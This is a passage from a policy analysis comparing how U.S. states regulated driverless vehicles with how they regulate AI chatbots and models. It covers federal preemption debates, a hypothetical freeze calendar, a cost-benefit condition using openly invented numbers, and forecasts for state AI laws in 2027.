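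The details are still in dispute. Weiser's department published draft rules in October 2026 and said it would concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations because, as Crenshaw (2026) argues in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a statement about enforcement does not bind the attorney general. The consumer and privacy groups EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Under its agreement with the state, which also covers the replacement law, xAI has 28 days after the rules are final to ask the court for an injunction (The Gazette, 2026).

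## How far the driverless-vehicle record predicts what will happen with AI

States have fifteen years of experience with driverless vehicles and about four with public chatbots. The driverless-vehicle record supports forecasts about AI only where the two technologies are alike in the features that let a government withdraw permission, and they differ in at least eight of those features.

### Eight differences

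| | Driverless vehicles | AI models and chatbots | Restricting AI after deployment is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical presence in the state | Cars, trucks and depots | Usually none, apart from data centers | Harder |
| Permit to revoke | In some states | None that depends on how a model behaves | Harder |
| Visible harm | Crashes, often on video | Clear in some uses, hidden in others | Harder for hidden harms |
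| Named operator | Usually one company per car | Developer, business customer and user | Harder |
| Confining the service to some states | Easy | Easy for a product, hard for training | Easier for uses |
| Daily users | Relatively few, in some cities | Hundreds of millions | Harder for bans, easier for narrow rules |
| Copies nobody can recall | None | Models with published weights | Harder |
| Organized opponents | Mainly the Teamsters | Parents, child-safety and privacy groups | Easier |

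A state can tow a robotaxi or refuse to register it. A chatbot may run on servers a thousand miles away, so the state can act only against the company, through fines and courts. States can act directly against data centers within their borders, and state and local governments have readily restricted them. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 28 state laws on data centers by July 1, and dozens of cities have paused construction. Washington and Maine took back tax breaks they had given data centers, which withdrew a subsidy rather than permission but was a step in the same direction.

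The lack of a permit matters more. Tennessee may have come closest to a substitute for one. According to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a new law there makes it a felony to knowingly train AI to provide emotional support, among other things, and lets courts order a company to shut down or retrain the model. Engine represents start-ups and opposes the law. Even by its account, someone has to win in court before a model goes offline, whereas California's DMV needed only its own finding to restrict Waymo.

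Harm from AI is easier to see in some uses than in others. Job applicants seldom know when software has rejected them, but parents who blame chatbots for a child's suicide have testified before Congress. Responsibility is also harder to assign when one firm builds a model and another uses it to screen tenants. Colorado's 2025 attempt to rewrite its AI law collapsed over that question. A consumer chatbot is closer to a robotaxi, since the developer usually runs the service under its own name.

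Companies can limit both AI services and driverless cars to certain places. Some therapy apps blocked users in Illinois, much as Waymo can keep its cars off one state's freeways. But developers cannot limit training by state in the same way. Engine reports that when OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law on advanced models, it described the result as a kind of reverse federalism, in which a few large states set the standard for everyone. A state that regulates training therefore has more influence than one that regulates robotaxis, and Congress has more reason to override it.

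Far more people use chatbots than driverless vehicles. Waymo provides more than half a million trips a week, while OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users worldwide. A legislature that banned chatbots outright would anger a large part of its electorate, but a rule about how chatbots talk to children would inconvenience few adults.

Allowing a technology first and restricting it later works worst for open-weight models, which anyone can download. A state that bans one cannot reach the copies already on people's computers, so restrictions on the model itself are effective only before release. The state can still act against the services around a model. California's AB 621, for instance, extends liability to providers that keep supporting a deepfake pornography service after receiving notice.

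AI's critics may also be better placed than the truck drivers were. Governor Gavin Newsom twice vetoed the Teamsters' bill on human drivers, and the union never got a law. In 2025 he also vetoed a strict bill on companion chatbots, but signed a narrower one on disclosure and usage warnings. The strict bill's supporters then filed a ballot measure with much of the same language, according to MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box*. OpenAI dropped its competing measure and joined the advocacy group Common Sense Media in backing a single one, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety*. In September 2026 Newsom signed a set of bills that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The threat of a public vote probably helped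 these bills become law, though it is hard to say how much.

A state is more likely to pass a narrow law that applies to every AI company than to pull one company's product within days, as California did with Cruise's robotaxis.

### The R Street reading

Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer draw the opposite lesson from the driverless record in *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, an April 2026 essay from the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government. They start with the failure of the two federal bills of 2017, which safety groups, unions, trial lawyers and insurers opposed. Driverless cars then proved safer than the average human driver in many conditions. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024, and Frazier and Thierer believe that an earlier start would have saved many of them. They call such losses an "invisible graveyard"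 because nobody can name the people a delay killed.

They think legislators are repeating the mistake with AI. More than 1,500 state proposals were pending when they wrote, and they thought many of these treated the present as safe and AI as the only source of risk. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models, while encouraging state programs such as AI literacy and regulatory sandboxes, which relax rules for companies testing new products.

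The general point about delay is sound, because a regulator who blocks a safer product causes deaths just as surely as one who admits a dangerous product. But the figure of 278,000 deaths is a poor guide to how many the bills would have prevented, and Frazier and Thierer concede that opponents are not to blame for all of them. Americans drive a little over 3 trillion miles a year, or about 22 trillion over those seven years. Even if driverless cars never killed anyone, they would have had to drive about 1% of those miles, or 220 billion, to prevent 1% of the deaths. That is more than 3,000 times the distance Waymo has driven in California since 2023. The argument is stronger for the 2030s, when a fleet that started growing earlier would be larger.

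It also assumes that state law held companies back. Texas adopted one of the most permissive laws in the country in 2017, but robotaxi service did not start in Austin until 2025. That was about a year and a half after California, whose rules were much stricter, let Waymo and Cruise charge for rides at all hours in San Francisco. In 2019 Cruise postponed a planned launch in San Francisco to do more testing because its software was not ready, a problem that a federal statute would not have solved.

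Companies do say they want a federal law. Ahsan and colleagues cite a 2025 industry survey in which more than 93% of chief executives of driverless-vehicle companies called a federal policy framework the most consequential step toward safe deployment. The survey is good evidence of what they prefer, but it does not show how much harm the lack of a framework has done.

Adams warned in an older R Street piece, *Self-driving cars are setting the stage for regulatory battle*, that without strong preemption any of about 7,300 state legislators could change the course of the technology, probably for the worse. Legislators have tried to restrict driverless vehicles, but governors vetoed the most restrictive bills that reached them, and no state that had allowed the vehicles later banned them.

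### The opposite reading

The other reading is that states dealt with the dangers as they appeared and the industry still grew. By July 2026, twenty-eight states allowed the deployment of driverless vehicles, and California continued to allow them in general while it acted against three companies.

Hung's *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in 2025. Hung, a law professor at City University of Hong Kong, argues that Congress learns from state experiments and would lose that evidence if it stopped them before writing its own standard. He prefers a federal floor, with waivers for states that want to try something different. Light's *Advisory Nonpreemption* uses driverless cars as an example of an innovation that unsettles the division of power between states and the federal government. Light wants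 that division to stay flexible as long as nobody knows whether local or national concerns will matter more.

*In Defense of Regulatory Federalism*, published in The Regulatory Review, responds to law professor Richard Pierce's proposal that federal agencies preempt state rules on both AI and driverless vehicles. It cites the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when state regulators tried to police abusive lending but a federal bank regulator, in 2004, exempted national banks from many of the state laws involved. The analogy is a useful warning, although a mortgage market can do far more damage than a robotaxi fleet before anyone notices.

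This reading gives the states as a whole too much credit. Federal investigators found that Arizona's weak oversight contributed to the fatal Uber crash, and for eight years Texas had no office that could stop an unsafe company. Most of the evidence that states managed the risk comes from California. The industry grew under state rules, but it might have grown faster without them.

### Evidence that would separate them

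Heavy trucks are the best comparison. Companies have hauled freight in driverless trucks in Texas since 2025, while California only began to permit tests in August 2026. Researchers could compare crash rates for driverless and human-driven trucks on the same Texas highways. If the driverless trucks crash much less often, researchers could estimate how many lives an earlier start in California would have saved. If the rates are about equal, the R Street case for trucks would rest on freight prices rather than safety.

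The most useful evidence on robotaxis is in companies' internal launch schedules, which would show whether software, money, federal standards or state permission delayed the launch in each city. If Waymo returns to California's freeways, comparing its work-zone entries per million freeway miles before and after the state's order would directly test whether such orders change how the cars drive.

An AI version would track how often companies delay or withhold products in states with stricter rules, and how people there fare compared with people in similar states. A natural first comparison would be between Illinois, which bans AI therapy, and its neighbors, although people's use of general chatbots would make the result less clear.

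### A freeze laid over the driverless calendar

Another test of the comparison is to suppose that Congress had frozen state rules on driverless vehicles, with terms like those of the 2025 House moratorium on AI laws. No state or city could then have enforced a law written for driverless vehicles unless it made deployment easier.

One version starts in September 2017, when the House passed its driverless-car bill, and the other in October 2020, when Waymo opened a driverless service to the general public in the Phoenix area. Waymo's paid service there, which began in 2018, mostly used cars with a safety driver. The table treats the District of Columbia as a state.

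| State action | Date | 3 years from Sept. 2017 | 10 years from Sept. 2017 | 3 years from Oct. 2020 | 10 years from Oct. 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona suspends Uber | March 2018 | Blocked | Blocked | Allowed | Allowed |
| California withdraws Pony.ai's permit | Late 2021 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| California gets Cruise to halve its fleet | August 2023 | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
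| California suspends Cruise | October 24, 2023 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| D.C. requires permits | March 2024 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| California sets duties after crashes (AB 1777) | 2024 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| Texas requires authorization | Law 2025, applied 2026 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| California adopts new DMV rules | April 2026 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
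| California penalizes blocking of first responders | October 2026 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |
| California bars Waymo from freeways | November 2026 | Allowed | Blocked | Allowed | Blocked |

The three-year freeze from 2017 would have blocked one of the ten actions, and the loss would have been small because Uber had already stopped testing. The freeze would also have suspended California's permit rules until 2020, but no company was offering driverless rides to the general public in those years, so the companies would have gained little.

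The three-year freeze from 2020 would have blocked two actions and nearly blocked the most important one, California's suspension of Cruise. Waymo opened its service on October 8, 2020, so the freeze would have expired 16 days before the suspension. Cruise's meeting with the DMV on October 3, 2023 would have fallen inside the freeze, and Cruise might then have had no permit to protect and no duty to meet anyone.

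Either ten-year freeze would have blocked almost everything. It would have bound Republican Texas as firmly as California and would still be in force today. It would also have had a real benefit, letting companies run driverless trucks in California as soon as the trucks were ready. The human-driver bills don't affect the comparison, because all of them failed without a freeze.

The calendar is artificial in one respect, because companies that did not need permits might have moved faster and had their accidents sooner. Even so, a freeze's start date matters as much as its length. A freeze on state AI laws would resemble the later start, because hundreds of millions of people already use AI products.

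Thierer's 2025 submission to a House working group, *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, presents a freeze on AI regulation as time to learn. Much of what regulators learned about driverless cars came from reports that California required. A freeze that also suspended reporting requirements would leave governments with less to learn from.

### When a freeze pays

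The trade-off can be written as a simple condition. A freeze of F years pays only if

C × F > p × q × H × (F − h)

The left side is what the freeze saves. C is the yearly cost of complying with differing state rules, and can include the value of products those rules would delay. The right side is the expected harm that a state would have stopped, where p is the chance that a serious harm appears, q is the chance that a state would act on it, H is the harm per year, and h is the year the harm appears.

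To illustrate the condition with invented numbers, let p = 0.3, q = 0.5, H = 10 and h = 1, with C and H in the same units, such as billions of dollars. A three-year freeze causes expected harm of 0.3 × 0.5 × 10 × 2 = 3, so it is worthwhile if C is above 1.0 a year. A ten-year freeze causes expected harm of 13.5, so C must be above 1.35 a year. The longer freeze needs a higher yearly saving because the first year, before the harm appears, makes up a smaller share of the period.

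That assumes a state is as likely to act when the freeze ends as it was before. If people and businesses come to depend on the technology in the meantime, the chance will fall. If r is the new chance and we count harm up to year T, the right side gains a second term, p × (q − r) × H × (T − F). Suppose T is 15, and r is 0.4 after a three-year freeze and 0.2 after a ten-year one.

| Assumption (invented numbers) | Break-even C, 3 years | Break-even C, 10 years |
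|---|---|---|
| State equally likely to act after the freeze | 1.0 | 1.35 |
| State less likely to act after the freeze | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Harm appears in year 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Harm is certain and already present (p = 1, h = 0) | 5 | 5 |

The second row reverses the order. The ten-year freeze still does more total harm (18 versus 6.6), but the short freeze brings only three years of savings, followed by twelve years in which a state may fail to act. A short freeze does little harm relative to its savings only if states are nearly as willing to act afterward as they were before.

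The driverless-vehicle record gives mixed evidence on whether lawmakers can restrict a technology after years of permitting it. Texas tightened its law after eight permissive years, but companies could easily meet the new duties. Congress could also extend a freeze on state AI laws, as it did with its ban on internet access taxes.

The last row is the most relevant to AI now. Sexual deepfakes and chatbots that mishandle suicidal teenagers are already causing harm, so a freeze on state rules about them has to save a great deal to be worthwhile. A freeze is easier to justify for rules aimed at harms that may never appear. But the condition doesn't work for a catastrophe, because it assumes that harm occurs at a yearly rate and that a state can stop it. If one incident does most of the damage, acting afterwards is too late, and what matters is whether a state rule would have prevented it.

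The condition also assumes that states act correctly. A state that restricts a safe product adds to C, which is a version of R Street's concern. If Congress passes a good federal rule in year 2, the harm from the freeze ends then, whatever F is.

### Which state AI rules are likeliest

Most AI bills fail. According to MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy*, states enacted 99 of the 634 AI bills introduced in 2024 (16%) and 144 of the 1,208 introduced in 2025 (12%). The rates are similar for health care, where Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026) counted 29 new laws from more than 280 bills, and for chatbots, where Brennen counted 14 from more than 100. The number of laws on a subject therefore depends largely on how many bills legislators introduce.

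Federal pressure seems to have changed which laws pass more than how many. In 2026, states had enacted 109 AI laws by July 1, compared with 121 by the same date in 2025, but the number of states that had enacted at least one fell from 39 to 29. Brennen found no simple partisan pattern among the states that held back. Legislators moved toward child safety and data centers, two subjects that President Trump's December 2025 order said federal law should leave to the states. Eight states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control passed laws on companion chatbots or something similar.

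By contrast, comprehensive proposals have become even rarer, according to IAPP's *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session* (2026), and Brennen reports that broad protection against algorithmic discrimination has almost completely collapsed. New York is the main exception, since its Senate passed a bill of that kind and sent it to the Assembly in June. The driverless-vehicle record shows the same pattern. Of the eleven attempts to tighten state rules, the four that succeeded left the product legal and regulated specific conduct, such as responding to emergency crews.

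The forecasts below cover 2027, when nearly every legislature is in session, including Texas's, which meets only in odd years. They assume Congress does not freeze state AI laws first. The percentages are judgments based on these rates, not the output of a model.

| Kind of state rule | Forecast for 2027 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots and children | At least ten states pass new or stronger laws | 90% |
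| AI in health insurance decisions or therapy | At least five states pass new limits | 85% |
| Sexual deepfakes | At least three states extend liability to toolmakers or hosts | 70% |
| The most advanced models | At least one more state requires safety frameworks and incident reports | 60% |
| Action against one company | A court order or settlement makes a company withdraw or disable an AI product or feature in a state | 60% |
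| Broad duty to prevent discrimination by automated systems | Any state passes one like Colorado's 2024 act | 10% |
| Power to suspend a released general-purpose model without going to court | Any state gives it to an agency | 3% |

The first two forecasts are the firmest, because laws of both kinds passed in several states in 2026 with support from both parties. Such laws would also survive most of the recent federal proposals, which mostly concern how companies develop models. For example, Roll Call reported that a document from Representative Trahan's office listed California's training-data disclosure law, and part of its watermarking law, among the laws the June draft would displace.

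The forecast about advanced models is much less certain. Massachusetts and New Jersey were considering proposals on advanced models or chatbots in July, but Illinois was the only state to pass a full law on advanced models in 2026. Connecticut adopted only the whistleblower protection. Legislators may also wait to see whether Congress acts.

The last two rows would change most after a disaster. If an accident killed many people and a clear chain of events led back to a named model, legislators could create within weeks the kind of suspension power that no state has been willing to create in advance. Driverless cars offer little guidance on how a legislature would respond, because no driverless vehicle has yet caused such an accident.
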